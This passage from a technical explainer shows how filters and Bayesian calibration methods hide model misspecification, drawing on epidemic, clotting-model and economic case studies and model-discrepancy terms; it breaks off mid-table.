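If the data are nearly free of noise, the filter estimates a rate of 0.24 as x goes from 0.2 to 0.248. Its next forecast is 0.248 × 1.24 = 0.308, which is 1.2% above the true value of 0.304. The filter then lowers the rate to 0.226 and continues. Its one-step forecasts are always slightly too high, but the error never exceeds about 2%, which a modest amount of measurement noise would hide.

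Over ten steps the result is very different. Starting from 0.2 with a rate of 0.24, the model predicts 0.2 × 1.24¹⁰ = 1.72. The true value is 0.84, and 1.72 is impossible for a share. More data don't help much, as later forecasts show:

| Steps since x = 0.2 | True x | Learned rate | Forecast for the next step (truth) | Forecast for ten steps ahead (truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.248 | 0.240 | 0.308 (0.304) | 2.13 (0.88) |
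| 5 | 0.511 | 0.169 | 0.597 (0.586) | 2.43 (0.97) |
| 9 | 0.786 | 0.082 | 0.850 (0.836) | 1.73 (0.99) |

A filter with a drifting rate gives a wide range for a forecast so far ahead, but in this case not wide enough. To follow the decline, the rate needs random steps with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the present rate of 0.24 is taken as known, the 95% range for the ten-step forecast from x = 0.2 is about 1.0 to 2.9, which still excludes the true value. The forecast is too high because the random walk is as likely to rise as to fall, whereas the real growth rate can only fall as x approaches the ceiling.

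The history of the estimates is misleading too. The real parameters were 0.3 and 1 throughout, but an analyst who saw the estimated rate drop from 0.24 to 0.08 in eight steps might look for an event that slowed adoption, such as a new regulation.

### Influenza in Hong Kong

Real filters compensate in the same way, and not only through parameters. In *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong*, Yang, Cowling and colleagues (2015) fitted an epidemic model to weekly influenza data from 1998 to 2013. In their model, susceptible people become infected, then recover and never become susceptible again. But real populations regain susceptibility as immunity fades and new strains appear. The data include 16 epidemics of the H3N2 strain. If each had infected 10% of the population, the model would have needed 160% of the population to be susceptible at the start.

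When cases began to rise, a filter update could make up for susceptible people missing from the model by raising their estimated number, because infection spreads faster in the model when more people are susceptible. Yang and colleagues write that the filters "partially compensate for model misspecification". Both of the filters they used, a particle filter with 3,000 particles and a variant of the ensemble Kalman filter with 500 copies, reproduced each of the series faithfully.

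Neither the particle filter nor the Kalman filter could track the data unaided for 16 years. In the second half of the record, the particle filter ran out of distinct particles and the Kalman filter's estimates diverged from the data. To keep the particle filter running, the researchers replaced the susceptibility and parameters of a small fraction of particles with random values at every update. They restarted the Kalman filter whenever its estimate differed from an observation by more than 20%, and artificially widened its spread. They attribute these problems to the length of the record, and such failures can occur even with a correct model. But the interventions also let the filters repeatedly restore susceptible people whom the equations had removed.

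During a forecast there are no updates. The model runs forward for 40 weeks from the latest estimates, with no way to replenish the susceptible population. The better of the two systems, the particle filter, had the following accuracy:

| When the forecast placed the peak | Timing correct within 1 week | Size correct within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 weeks ahead | 37% | 37% |
| In the current week | 51% | 50% |
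| 1–2 weeks ago | 73% | 78% |

The system could reproduce 16 years of data, but its predictions of an approaching peak were correct slightly more than a third of the time. Neither filter could predict when an epidemic would start or how long it would last.

The missing replenishment does not explain all of this, because Hong Kong's epidemics are also irregular, and some last for more than a year. The filters clearly did better than guesses based on the timing of past epidemics. From three weeks before the actual peak onwards, their forecasts were about as accurate as those for New York, where epidemics are more regular. When most copies of the model predicted similar timing for an H3N2 peak, accuracy reached 93%. The forecasts were useful, but the filters' close fit to past data was poor evidence of how useful they would be, since the filters could revise the susceptible population every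 week.

### An epidemic model with a missing stage

Estimates of the number of susceptible people can be checked against the true number in a simulation, but not with real influenza data. In *A Likelihood Approach for Real-Time Calibration of Stochastic Compartmental Epidemic Models*, Zimmer, Yaesoubi and Cohen (2017) generated epidemics from a model in which newly infected people pass through an "exposed" stage before they can infect others. They fitted a model without that stage to the weekly number of diagnoses, using four methods: a particle filter, an ensemble Kalman filter, a simpler method that treats each week's count as independent, and a new method of their own.

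All four methods performed well by most measures, including predictions of future diagnoses, but all failed to estimate the effective reproduction number accurately once the epidemic had peaked. This number is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect at that moment. It equals the basic reproduction number, which applies when everyone is susceptible, multiplied by the share of people still susceptible. With no exposed stage in the model, every method overestimated the number of susceptible people.

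A hypothetical example shows why the error appears late. Suppose a disease with a basic reproduction number of 2.5 spreads through a population of 10,000, and the model counts 500 exposed people as susceptible. When 8,000 people are truly susceptible, the model counts 8,500, so its effective reproduction number is about 6% too high. After a severe epidemic, when only 1,000 are truly susceptible, the model counts 1,500, so its effective reproduction number is 50% too high (0.375 instead of 0.25). The miscount is still 500 people, but that is now half the number who are truly susceptible.

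Zimmer and colleagues also added random errors to the diagnosis counts and found that the wrong structure did far more harm than the noise. Their misspecification was mild, so the good predictions may not carry over to worse models. The case still matters for policy because a health authority might use the effective reproduction number to decide when to lift restrictions, and it could not tell from the accurate weekly predictions that this number was wrong.

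### Why the state can stay accurate

In the first table of this section, the crowd estimate is never more than about two people off after an update, while the error in α grows to almost five arrivals an hour. The camera measures the crowd directly, so each reading corrects most of the error added since the last one, but α can be estimated only through the model.

*An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering Under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound on the error in the state. It compares a filter that uses the wrong dynamics with the ideal filter that uses the right ones, when both receive the same data. It measures the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two filters assign to the same event and ranges from 0 to 1.

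Let ε be the largest distance that one prediction step with the wrong dynamics can create when both filters start from the same estimate. Let C be the factor by which a full cycle of prediction and update shrinks an existing distance, on average and in the least favourable cycle. The average distance a_t after cycle t then satisfies

a_t ≤ C·a_{t−1} + ε

Over many cycles, the contributions add up to at most ε(1 + C + C² + …), so the long-run average distance is at most

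ε / (1 − C)

The wrong dynamics introduce a new error at every step, but the total stays limited because the older errors keep shrinking.

The bound requires that the observation model is correct, that no update increases the distance on average, and that C is below 1. The first condition excludes a camera that counts passers-by. Even when all three conditions hold, the bound is informative only if ε + C is less than 1, since no distance can exceed 1.

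Suppose a state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the true dynamics keep its expected next value within 0.5σ of zero, and the wrong model's expected value is never more than 0.1σ from the true one. Then ε is 0.04, and González and colleagues' formula for the shrinkage from prediction alone gives a factor of at most 0.38. If the updates do not increase the distance, the bound is 0.04/0.62, or about 0.065, so on average the two filters' probabilities for any event differ by at most 6.5 percentage points. If the expected value can instead lie up to 2σ from zero, the factor rises to 0.95 and the bound to 0.88, which is almost no guarantee.

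The condition on updates can fail when the wrong filter is overconfident. González and colleagues calculate the effect of a single observation with noise variance 1 when the ideal forecast has mean 0 and variance 1 and the wrong forecast has mean 2. If the wrong forecast also has variance 1, the update reduces the average distance between the two from 0.68 to 0.52. If its variance is only 0.1, the distance increases slightly. They prove that, for a single Gaussian state variable, the update cannot increase the average distance if the wrong filter's forecast variance is at least as large as the ideal one's. But they show that this ordering of the variances persists over time only for Kalman filters that share the true dynamics. With wrong dynamics, a modeller has to check it separately.

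The bound covers only the state after each update, so the parameters can be badly wrong even when the state is accurate. In the growth example, the rate of 0.24 has no counterpart in the true equations. The bound also doesn't cover forecasts beyond the last observation. Each new reading in that example keeps the estimate of x close to the truth, but once the readings stop, the model multiplies any remaining error by 1.24 at every step, and its forecast keeps growing past the ceiling.

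## Good fit, false precision and the checks that can expose them

A close fit to the data, accurate uncertainty estimates and correct equations are separate properties of a calibrated model, but they are easy to confuse. The usual measure of whether uncertainty estimates are accurate is coverage, the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. A method's 95% intervals should therefore contain the true value in 95% of cases.

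A close fit guarantees neither good coverage nor correct equations. In the growth example, the one-step forecasts stayed within about 2% of the truth, but the model had no ceiling on growth, and its 95% range for the ten-step forecast missed the true value. Good coverage does not guarantee correct equations either. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day states the uncertainty correctly without any model of the weather.

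### Overconfident Ebola estimates

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, many researchers estimated the basic reproduction number by fitting deterministic models to cumulative case counts. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested this practice on simulated outbreaks whose true reproduction number they knew. They used a model with random variation in transmission to generate 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement noise. They then fitted a deterministic version of the model to each outbreak's weekly case counts and, separately, to its cumulative counts.

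Both sets of estimates were about right on average, and the fits to running totals looked very good. But the 99% intervals from running totals contained the true reproduction number only about 25% of the time.

King and colleagues give three reasons for the overconfidence. A counting error in one week remains in every later running total, so the errors in successive totals are correlated, but the fitting method treats them as independent. Running totals are also smooth, so the method underestimates the measurement noise. Finally, a deterministic model leaves out the randomness of transmission, so the uncertainty of its forecasts grows too slowly.

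Fitting a model to running totals can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. Suppose the door counter at the shopping centre records arrivals for 39 hours, with an average of 50 an hour and a standard deviation of 7. The mean of the hourly counts has a standard error of 7/√39, or about 1.1. If a modeller instead fits the line αt to the running total, the estimate of α has a real standard error of 1.2, but the usual least-squares formula gives 0.1. A nominal 99% interval based on that formula would contain the true rate less than a fifth of the time.

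Part of the error in this study was in the noise model. The deterministic equations described the average course of an outbreak well enough to give roughly unbiased estimates, and fitting the weekly counts recovered the true measurement noise.

Published Ebola models show the same pattern. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 studies and found that the median interval for the reproduction number was about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts, though the comparison was small, with 11 models against 5. They also found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no further response to the epidemic were too high, and a better noise model would not have corrected that assumption.

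### A clotting model with the wrong constants

In *ParetoEnsembles.jl*, Varner (2026) studied a case in which the error was in the equations. The model describes how blood produces thrombin, an enzyme that forms clots, and has 42 rate constants. Varner changed six of the constants by 30%, simulated noisy data at three concentrations of the protein that triggers clotting, and fitted the original model to these data by adjusting ten other constants. No setting of those ten could reproduce the data exactly.

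The fitted curves still followed the data closely because the ten constants compensated for much of the error. At three concentrations that Varner left out of the fit, the predicted thrombin peaks were within 4–6% of the true values. Yet the 95% intervals contained the true curve at only 31–48% of time points.

Part of this shortfall occurs even with the correct model. Varner's intervals are the spread of predictions from parameter sets that fit almost equally well, not Bayesian posteriors, and with the correct model their average coverage was 87–90%, also below 95%. The wrong constants still lowered coverage much further, to 31–48%, and the errors in the peak predictions did not reveal this drop. Those errors were 6–7% with the correct model, slightly larger than with the wrong one.

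A model with the right equations can fit the data well and still have the wrong parameters. One constant estimated with the correct model was wrong by a factor of five, because other constants could compensate for it.

### Testing the innovations

In real applications nobody knows the true curve, so modellers need checks that use only the data. The most common checks examine the innovations. If a Kalman filter's assumptions hold, its innovations average zero, have the variance the filter computes, and are white, meaning uncorrelated from one step to the next.

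The normalised innovation squared (NIS) tests the variance that the filter computes for the innovation. It is the squared innovation divided by that variance. In the first shopping-centre example, the innovation was 10 and its variance was 125, so the NIS was 100/125, or 0.8. With one measurement per step, the NIS of a correct filter averages 1 and follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) uses the corresponding result for a run of K steps, where the sum of the NIS values follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom.

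A low average means that the filter is underconfident. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) points out that a high average can mean that the filter is overconfident or that its estimates are biased. The test therefore does not identify the cause of a high average.

In the morning example, the filter wrongly raised the arrival rate α from 50 to 54.8 because its model ignored people's dislike of crowds. The NIS values for the four hours were 1.04, 0.82, 0.19 and 0.00, which add up to about 2.1. For four steps, any sum between 0.5 and 11.1 passes at the 5% level, so the filter passes easily even though α is almost 10% too high. The example had no random noise, but adding noise of the size the filter assumes would only raise the expected sum to about 6, still within that range.

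The NIS squares the innovations, so it doesn't reflect the fact that all four were positive. A whiteness test can detect such runs by measuring the correlation between each innovation and the next. This works well when data are plentiful. *Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015) describes using a Kalman filter to track a tiny vibrating object with laser light. The spectrum of the innovations had sharp peaks between 2 and 5 MHz, caused by features that the model left out. Detecting such frequencies takes millions of readings a second.

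Two common practices weaken these tests, and the first is tuning. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) adjusts a filter until its normalised errors follow the chi-square distribution. This is a sensible way to choose noise variances, but a good NIS on the data used for tuning is no longer evidence that the equations are right, because the tuned process noise may be compensating for an error in them.

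The other practice is to discard observations that are far from the forecast. Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, shows that this lowers the average NIS even in a perfect filter. If the modeller drops every innovation beyond 1.96 standard deviations, the average falls from 1 to 0.76. If the real variance is twice what the filter computes, the average after the same cut is 0.99, close to the 1 expected from a correct filter with nothing discarded. The only remaining sign of the error is that the filter rejects 17% of the observations instead of 5%.

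### What 10 or 20 observations can reveal

Many social and economic statistics appear only once a year, so a filter may have only 10 or 20 observations. With 10 observations, an average NIS between 0.32 and 2.05 passes at the 5% level, and with 20 the range narrows to between 0.48 and 1.71.

For a whiteness test, the estimated correlation between neighbouring innovations is roughly normal, with mean ρ (the true correlation) and variance (1 − ρ²)/n. The test detects a problem if the estimate lies beyond ±1.96/√n. With n = 10 the threshold is 0.62, so even a true correlation of 0.5 usually goes unnoticed. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting several faults:

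| Fault | Test | 10 observations | 20 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.3 | Whiteness | 15% | 26% | 86% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | Whiteness | 33% | 63% | Over 99% |
| Constant bias of half a standard deviation | Average innovation | 35% | 61% | Over 99% |
| Constant bias of half a standard deviation | NIS | 10% | 13% | 38% |
| Real variance twice the computed one | NIS | 42% | 65% | Over 99% |

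These figures are probably optimistic. In short series, the estimated correlation tends to be too close to zero, which makes the whiteness test weaker than the formula suggests. The calculation also assumes that the fault stays the same size, but a filter that keeps adjusting its parameters removes part of the fault from later innovations. Passing the whiteness test with 10 or 20 annual observations is therefore very weak evidence that the equations are right.

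### Comparing simulated data with real data

Another check is to run the fitted model forward many times without updates and see whether the simulated data resemble the real data. King and colleagues did this after fitting a stochastic epidemic model to weekly Ebola counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The simulations reproduced the overall trend but varied more from week to week than the real counts did.

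To compare how erratic the real and simulated epidemics were, King and colleagues calculated the correlation between each week's cases and the previous week's, in the data and in 500 simulations. For Guinea, Liberia and the three countries combined, the correlation was higher in the data than in almost all the simulations, which means the simulations were too erratic. King and colleagues point out that process noise can partly compensate for wrong equations. A model that needs too much noise to match the data will produce simulations with this problem.

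They suggest that the equations misrepresented who infects whom. In the model, anyone in a country is equally likely to infect anyone else, but the real epidemic moved between local hotspots. This matters for policy because movement restrictions make sense against hotspots, but a model without geography can't represent them.

Whether a model appears to fit depends on which features of the data the modeller compares. The fit to the Sierra Leone data looked acceptable on the week-to-week correlation, but less so when King and colleagues applied stricter tests. A model can also reproduce every feature the modeller compares and still be wrong about others.

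### Forecasting several steps ahead

Longer forecasts are a harder test than one-step forecasts because no new observations correct them along the way. The test data must be data the filter has not already used.

In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) examined weekly forecasts for one region of Sierra Leone during the Ebola epidemic. The transmission rate in their model drifted as a random walk, which allowed the model to follow past data closely. To test the model's stated uncertainty, they checked where each week's actual case count fell within the forecast distribution. If the stated uncertainty is accurate, the counts should fall equally often in each tenth of the distribution. A low p-value indicates that they were not spread evenly.

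They compared the epidemic model with a simple autoregressive model, which predicts case numbers from earlier case numbers and contains nothing about infection:

| Weeks ahead | p-value, epidemic model | p-value, autoregressive model | Average error in cases, epidemic model | Average error in cases, autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 42 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 65 | 60 |
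| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 93 | 73 |

At one week, neither model showed clear signs of misstated uncertainty, although one of them had no epidemic mechanism. By four weeks, the p-value was below 0.01 for every version of the epidemic model. The table shows the version that did best in hindsight. The version Funk and colleagues published during the epidemic did worse, with a p-value of 0.02 at one week. They write that they would have noticed this if they had scored their forecasts as the data came in.

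The longer forecasts were mostly too high. The estimated reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.3 in early February 2015, but the model had no way to predict a further fall, so each forecast continued from the latest value. Funk and colleagues warn that the flexibility that produced the good fit "might mask underlying misspecifications".

Forecast tests require a lot of data. Twenty annual observations contain only two separate ten-year periods, and the first is needed for calibration. The tests also reveal little if the new data resemble the old. For example, Varner fitted the clotting model at concentrations of 5, 15 and 25 and tested it at 10, 20 and 30. The adjustments that compensated for the wrong constants at the first three concentrations also worked fairly well at the other three.

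### Constants that drift

If the estimate of a supposedly constant parameter keeps moving, the model may be missing something. Economists have studied this warning sign in DSGE models, which derive the behaviour of an economy from the choices of households and firms. In *Estimating time-varying DSGE models using minimum distance methods*, Giraitis, Kapetanios and colleagues found that many of the parameters assumed to be constant in such a model "change substantially" in US data.

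Canova, Ferroni and Matthes (2020), in *Detecting and Analyzing the Effects of Time-Varying Parameters in DSGE Models*, developed a test for drift. The economist fits the model with constant parameters and checks whether past data, such as last quarter's output and consumption, can predict its forecast errors. If they can, the model has left something out. Canova and colleagues tried the test on 200 simulated datasets for each of several situations. It reported drift in the following shares of them:

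| What the fitted model left out | 150 periods | 500 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Parameters that drift on their own | 78% | 100% |
| Parameters that depend on the capital stock | 99% | 100% |
| Variable use of existing capacity (parameters constant) | 80% | 100% |
| Delays in building new capital (parameters constant) | 11% | 49% |
| Changes in the size of shocks (parameters constant) | 0% | 0% |

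The test detects drift well, but it often gives a false positive when the real problem is a missing mechanism, and it misses some omissions. A second test, which measures how far the data depart from the model's predicted optimal choices, gave fewer false positives but missed more real drift, especially in the shorter series. Even that series has 150 periods, far more than 20.

When Canova and colleagues applied their method to a model of US banking, they found parameter drift and allowed the share of funds that bankers can divert for themselves to vary. The estimated strength of consumers' habits then fell from 0.43 to 0.21. Habits make spending respond slowly, and in the original model the habit parameter had partly compensated for the missing changes in banking. The model fitted better still when the diverted share depended on the banks' net worth instead of drifting on its own. The apparent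 drift was better described as a missing feedback loop, though the researchers add that this loop still needs a proper economic explanation.

The growth example allows a similar diagnosis. The learned rate was 0.240 when x was 0.2 and 0.082 when x was 0.73. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at about x = 1, which is the ceiling the model lacks. However, x rose steadily throughout, so an outside influence that weakened growth year by year could have produced the same rates. (Rival structures can share an entire history.)

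Inoue, Kuo and Rossi (2020), in *Identifying the sources of model misspecification*, try to locate the error in a model. They add random disturbances, which they call margins, to particular parts of the model, such as the cost of labour or the return on bonds. If a margin explains much of the variation in the data, they suspect an error in that part. When they left labour supply shocks out of a model fitted to 100 simulated observations, the labour margin's share of the variation in interest rates rose from 5% to 35%.

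They then applied the method to a standard model of the US economy from 1954 to 2004. Without margins, the model attributed 62% of the unpredicted variation in next-quarter wage growth to shocks to wage mark-ups, the amount by which workers' market power raises wages. With margins, that share fell to about 10%, and a labour-market margin accounted for 58%. The original model had therefore attributed to mark-ups wage changes that it could not properly explain.

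Inoue and colleagues caution that one margin can respond to several kinds of error, and one error can affect several margins. They also assume that the margins vary independently of the rest of the economy, which may not be true if the model is missing a feedback loop.

Drift can also be real. In Sierra Leone, Ebola transmission probably did fall, as people changed their behaviour and more isolation beds became available.

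### Errors that pass every check

All these checks depend on the error leaving some trace in the data. As the linear analysis of bias showed, an error leaves no trace if changes in the parameters can reproduce its effect exactly.

In the version of the door-count example where six staff arrive every hour, the filter counts them as shoppers, and its estimate settles at 56 shoppers an hour instead of 50. The filter's innovations are still white and have the right variance, and simulated counts look like real ones. Forecasts of the door count are accurate at any horizon, with correct coverage, and the estimate does not drift.

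Then the shopping centre opens a separate staff entrance. The count at the main door falls to 50 an hour, and within a few hours the innovations turn negative and the estimate starts to drop. The checks detect a change, but they do not show that the old estimate was wrong. A manager who takes the new estimate at face value will conclude that 11% of the shoppers have stopped coming. Counting staff badges at the door for an hour on the first morning could have prevented this mistake.

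## Model-discrepancy terms in Bayesian calibration

A modeller who suspects that the equations are wrong can add a term for the error, called the model discrepancy, and estimate it along with the parameters. The discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model at its best or true parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, made it part of a general method. They wanted predictions to include the uncertainty about the parameters that remains after fitting, and to correct for errors visible even at the best-fitting values. They tried the method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk and on a simulated nuclear accident.

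Their equation is

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

x stands for the known conditions of each observation, such as the effort put into O'Hagan's simple machine, and δ is an unknown function of those conditions. The original version also multiplies the model by an unknown scale factor, which many later papers drop. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for everything unknown, so the modeller must assign probabilities to whole functions. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process for this.

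### Gaussian processes and the length scale

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, define it by the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The modeller specifies a mean, which is usually zero for δ, a standard deviation, and a rule for how the correlation between two values falls with the distance between their inputs. A common rule is

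correlation = exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale. With a length scale of 1, the values of δ at two efforts 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88. At a distance of 1 the correlation is 0.61, and at a distance of 3 it is 0.01. A long length scale therefore means a slowly changing curve, and a short one allows many wiggles.

Suppose δ has a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and an exact measurement shows that it is −0.12 at an effort of 2. At 2.5, the expected value of δ becomes 0.88 × (−0.12), or about −0.11, and its standard deviation falls to 0.09. At an effort of 5, the expected value is still almost zero and the standard deviation is still 0.2. An observation of δ is informative only within a few length scales. This is a serious limitation when x is time, because every forecast then lies beyond the last observation, and the expected correction soon returns to nearly zero.

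### Why data cannot separate θ from δ

Let r(x) be the real response. For any θ at all, choose

δ(x) = r(x) − model(x, θ)

Then model(x, θ) + δ(x) = r(x) for every x, so every θ fits reality perfectly.

O'Hagan concludes from this that even unlimited observations would reveal only the sum of the model and δ, within the range of the data. They would not reveal θ, so θ is not identifiable from the data alone. The same confounding is easy to see in the simple machine, where the model says that output is βx and the real β is 0.65:

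| Effort | Real output | δ if β = 0.65 | δ if β = 0.566 | δ if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

All three values of β fit exactly, so only the priors can favour one over another. A prior centred on zero generally favours small discrepancies, and the true β requires the largest discrepancy in this table.

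The most probable θ continues to depend on the prior for the discrepancy δ however many observations there are, whereas in most Bayesian problems the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) cites a proof of this by Tuo and Wu.

### The simple machine with a discrepancy term

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the machine in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). According to O'Hagan's summary of their results, with a generic zero-mean Gaussian process for δ, the posterior for β was much wider than without δ and no longer got worse as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65.

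Predictions within the range of the data improved. At an effort of 1.5, they were accurate and became more accurate with more data. At an effort of 6, outside the measured range of 0 to 4, the prediction was still acceptable, but more data did not improve it. Predictions deteriorated at higher efforts, where δ had returned to its prior and only the calibrated model was left.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added what an engineer would know about the machine. Since β is defined as the slope of the output curve at zero effort, both δ and its slope must be zero there. Friction takes a growing share of the work as effort rises, so δ must fall, and they required its slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. This information improved both the estimate of β and the extrapolation.

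A small calculation shows how the prior does this. Take two exact measurements, at efforts of 2 and 4, and treat all values of β as equally probable beforehand. Let x be the vector of the two efforts, y the vector of outputs and K the prior covariance matrix of δ at those efforts. The posterior for β then has mean

xᵀK⁻¹y / xᵀK⁻¹x

and variance 1/(xᵀK⁻¹x). If δ has a prior standard deviation of 1, the results are as follows (posterior standard deviations in parentheses):

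| Length scale of δ | β with a generic δ | β if δ and its slope are zero at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 (0.23) | 0.55 (0.23) |
| 2 | 0.54 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.23) |
| 4 | 0.52 (0.19) | 0.64 (0.06) |

With a length scale of 4, knowing how δ behaves at the origin brings the estimate close to the real value and makes it three times as precise. With a length scale of 1, it makes no difference, because δ's behaviour at the origin then has almost no bearing on its behaviour at an effort of 2. The modeller therefore also needs grounds for expecting δ to be smooth. To extrapolate, the modeller also has to know how δ behaves where there are no data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

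### Redefining the parameter

If the data cannot identify the real θ, one option is to estimate a different value. In L2 calibration, Tuo and Wu define the parameter as the value that minimises the squared gap between model and reality, integrated over a chosen range of inputs. The data can identify this value if it is unique, but it need not equal the real θ. For the machine at efforts between 0.1 and 4, it is 0.566, which differs from the real θ and is the same pseudo-true value that ordinary least squares approaches with no discrepancy term.

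Plumlee brings a similar definition into the Kennedy–O'Hagan framework. If θ* minimises the integrated squared gap, the derivative of that integral with respect to θ must be zero at θ*, which gives

∫ [∂model(x, θ*)/∂θ] δ(x) dx = 0

The discrepancy δ must be orthogonal to the model's sensitivity to its parameters θ. Plumlee's prior, an orthogonal Gaussian process, allows only discrepancies that meet this condition. Calibration then attributes any part of the structural error that a change in θ could imitate to θ, and only the rest to δ.

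In the door-count example, where the model omits 14 staff, the orthogonal prior rules out the real rate of 50 but allows the fitted rate of 56. The prior requires the residuals, each multiplied by its sensitivity, to sum to zero. At the fitted rate, the sum is 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 0. At the real rate, the residual is 14 at every hour, so the sum is 84.

Plumlee accepts this consequence and does not distinguish between parameters with a physical meaning and those without one. His example is a ball falling through air, with a model that omits air resistance. The real initial velocity is −1 and the real acceleration due to gravity is 10, but over the first unit of time the model matches the ball's height better with −1.5 and 6. These values are good for predicting the height in that period, but they would badly mislead a physicist who wants to measure gravity.

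Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes*, compared the generic and orthogonal priors by fitting a straight line plus δ to noisy data from the curve 2 + 2x + 3x² − 5x³. With the generic prior, the posterior for the line was still broad after 1,000 observations, and its peak did not approach the least-squares line. With the orthogonal prior, the posterior concentrated near that line at every sample size, and the estimates of the line and of δ were no longer correlated.

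This makes the line useful for summarizing the data, but not for describing the curve's mechanism. For data spread evenly between −1 and 1, as theirs roughly were, the least-squares slope is −1, while the real slope at zero is +2. The line is even worse for extrapolation, predicting about 1 at x = 2, where the true value is −22. Far from the data, the orthogonal method's uncertainty approached the prior standard deviation of δ, which Kuppa and colleagues had set to 1.

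### Putting the error inside the model

A correction added to a model's output can break rules that the model itself obeys. In the shopping centre, a δ added to the head count could make people appear from nowhere, but an uncertain adjustment to the departure rate could not. This is the attraction of embedded error, which places the correction inside the equations or the parameters. (A filter can do something similar by adding error terms to its dynamics.)

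Kuppa and colleagues tested the idea on an advection-diffusion-reaction equation. They deleted a cosine and half of a sine from its source term and put an orthogonal Gaussian process in their place. The process recovered the shape of the missing terms, and the largest prediction error fell from 0.4 to 0.008. The parameter estimate was also close to the true value, because the least-squares value happened to be close to it.

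The test was also favourable because the researchers knew which part of the equation was wrong. They discuss a second model, the sum of a sine and an exponential, fitted to data that follow the exponential of a cubic. A correction inside the sine would do little good there. They suggest using such failures to diagnose a model, by trying the correction in different parts and seeing where it helps. This works only if modellers try the faulty part.

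Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, put the correction in the parameters. They replace each parameter with

θ₀ + κ(x)

where θ₀ is an expert's best estimate and κ is a Gaussian process. A shrinkage prior keeps κ near zero unless the data strongly support a change. An additional δ, orthogonal to the model's sensitivities, covers errors that no change in the parameters can explain.

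The main test of the new method used 100 simulated observations from a formula with two parameters, whose real values were 1.5 and 1.75 and whose best estimates were both 1. The model omitted the formula's cos(x) term. The new method's uncertainty bands contained both real values, while the Kennedy–O'Hagan posteriors for the parameters were neither precise nor accurate. But the Kennedy–O'Hagan method was much better at recovering the missing term. Its typical error was 0.2 times the term's range, compared with 1.3 times for the new method. When the real parameters varied with x, the typical error was 0.53 times the range for Kennedy–O'Hagan and 1.2 times for the new method. The new method did not recover the size of the missing term, since its error was larger than the term's whole range in both cases.

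The method also depends on accurate best estimates and on the strength of the shrinkage. Myhill and colleagues searched more than 1,000 combinations of settings for simulated problems whose answers they knew. For real applications, they recommend starting with tight limits on κ and relaxing them only if the parameter has a physical reason to vary. They acknowledge that the method does not eliminate the identifiability problem.

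### A method aimed at extrapolation

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, try to recover the real parameters and use them to predict beyond the data. They split the gap between reality and the model into three parts: the discrepancy at the real parameter values, a part that grows in proportion to the error in the parameters, and a remainder for more complicated effects. To make the parameters identifiable, they choose one region for each parameter and assume that the discrepancy at the real values has a known average over each region. Without better information, they set these averages to zero.

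This is an informative prior, and it can be wrong. In the simple machine, friction always reduces output, so δ is negative at every effort above zero. Assuming that δ averages zero over efforts from 0.1 to 4 would give a β of 0.574, hardly better than least squares.

In the first simulated test, the true parameter value was 2.5 and the prior allowed values from 1.5 to 3.5. With 61 observations, the typical error over 50 repetitions was 0.54 for the Kennedy–O'Hagan method, 0.80 for L2 calibration and 0.01 for the new method. Increasing the number of observations from 11 to 61 did not improve either older method.

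The size of this advantage is hard to interpret. The true discrepancy in the test averages zero, as the method assumes. In another test, Li and Xiong varied the assumed integral of the discrepancy from −1 to 1. According to their identifiability argument, this should have lowered the estimate by 1, but it stayed close to the real value of 2. Something other than the assumption must have kept it there. In all their simulated tests, the real value was exactly at the midpoint of the prior's range, so a method that always returned the midpoint would have made no error.

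Their test on industrial data is more informative. It concerns mirrors for the machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Heat damages the mirrors and reduces the share of light they reflect. Li and Xiong calibrated a simplified model of this process, with two unknown parameters, on samples heated to 400 degrees or less. They then predicted the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees:

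| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
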